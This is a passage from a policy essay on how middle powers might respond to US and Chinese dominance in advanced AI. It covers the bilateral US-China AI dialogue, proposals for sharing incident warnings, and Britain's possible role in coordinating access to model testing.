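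Changing how the United States develops AI would be much harder. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that if much of the world passed rules that slowed the spread of AI and reduced its revenue, companies would have less reason to invest so ambitiously. But he thinks the two great powers' home markets might be enough to sustain further progress. Countries that tried this would also give up useful products at home, with no assurance that American developers would become more careful. Governments may also come to see advanced AI mainly as a military resource. If they do, AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* predicts that they will closely control its spread to third countries, which would make both access and test results harder to obtain.

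In September 2026 the two producer states, the United States and China, announced a dialogue on AI that includes no other country. Other countries would benefit if it led the two governments to control their companies' agents better or to warn each other of accidents. But Australia couldn't use it to demand an explanation for the Medicare breach. The two governments could also make a deal that benefits them at everyone else's expense, such as agreeing to keep the strongest models to themselves.

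There is little sign of such a deal yet. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman writes that they agreed nothing of significance and calls the meeting chilling. A summit of presidents is a poor guide to what officials might achieve in a separate dialogue on AI, so it would be wrong to dismiss that dialogue. Middle powers could ask both governments to share a summary of each session or pass on incident warnings, without taking part in the talks themselves.

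Middle powers would have a better chance of getting what they ask for if they asked together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show they are stronger when they act together. In October, Chatham House also raised the possibility of Britain leading their coordination on AI. Other countries have good reasons to want Britain involved. It has the best testers of any middle power and coordinates the international network of AI institutes, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

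But Britain has a lot to lose by annoying Washington. It regained early access to American models only in October, and Leicht expects it to seek its own deal with the United States before joining a rival project. If the White House offered Britain secure testing rights on condition that it kept the results to itself, the rest of the group would gain nothing. Other members should agree early with Britain on what it would share, and avoid making every joint activity depend on British access. A common clause on incident reports would be a good first project, because ministries in London, Canberra and Tokyo could add it to their own contracts without asking Washington.
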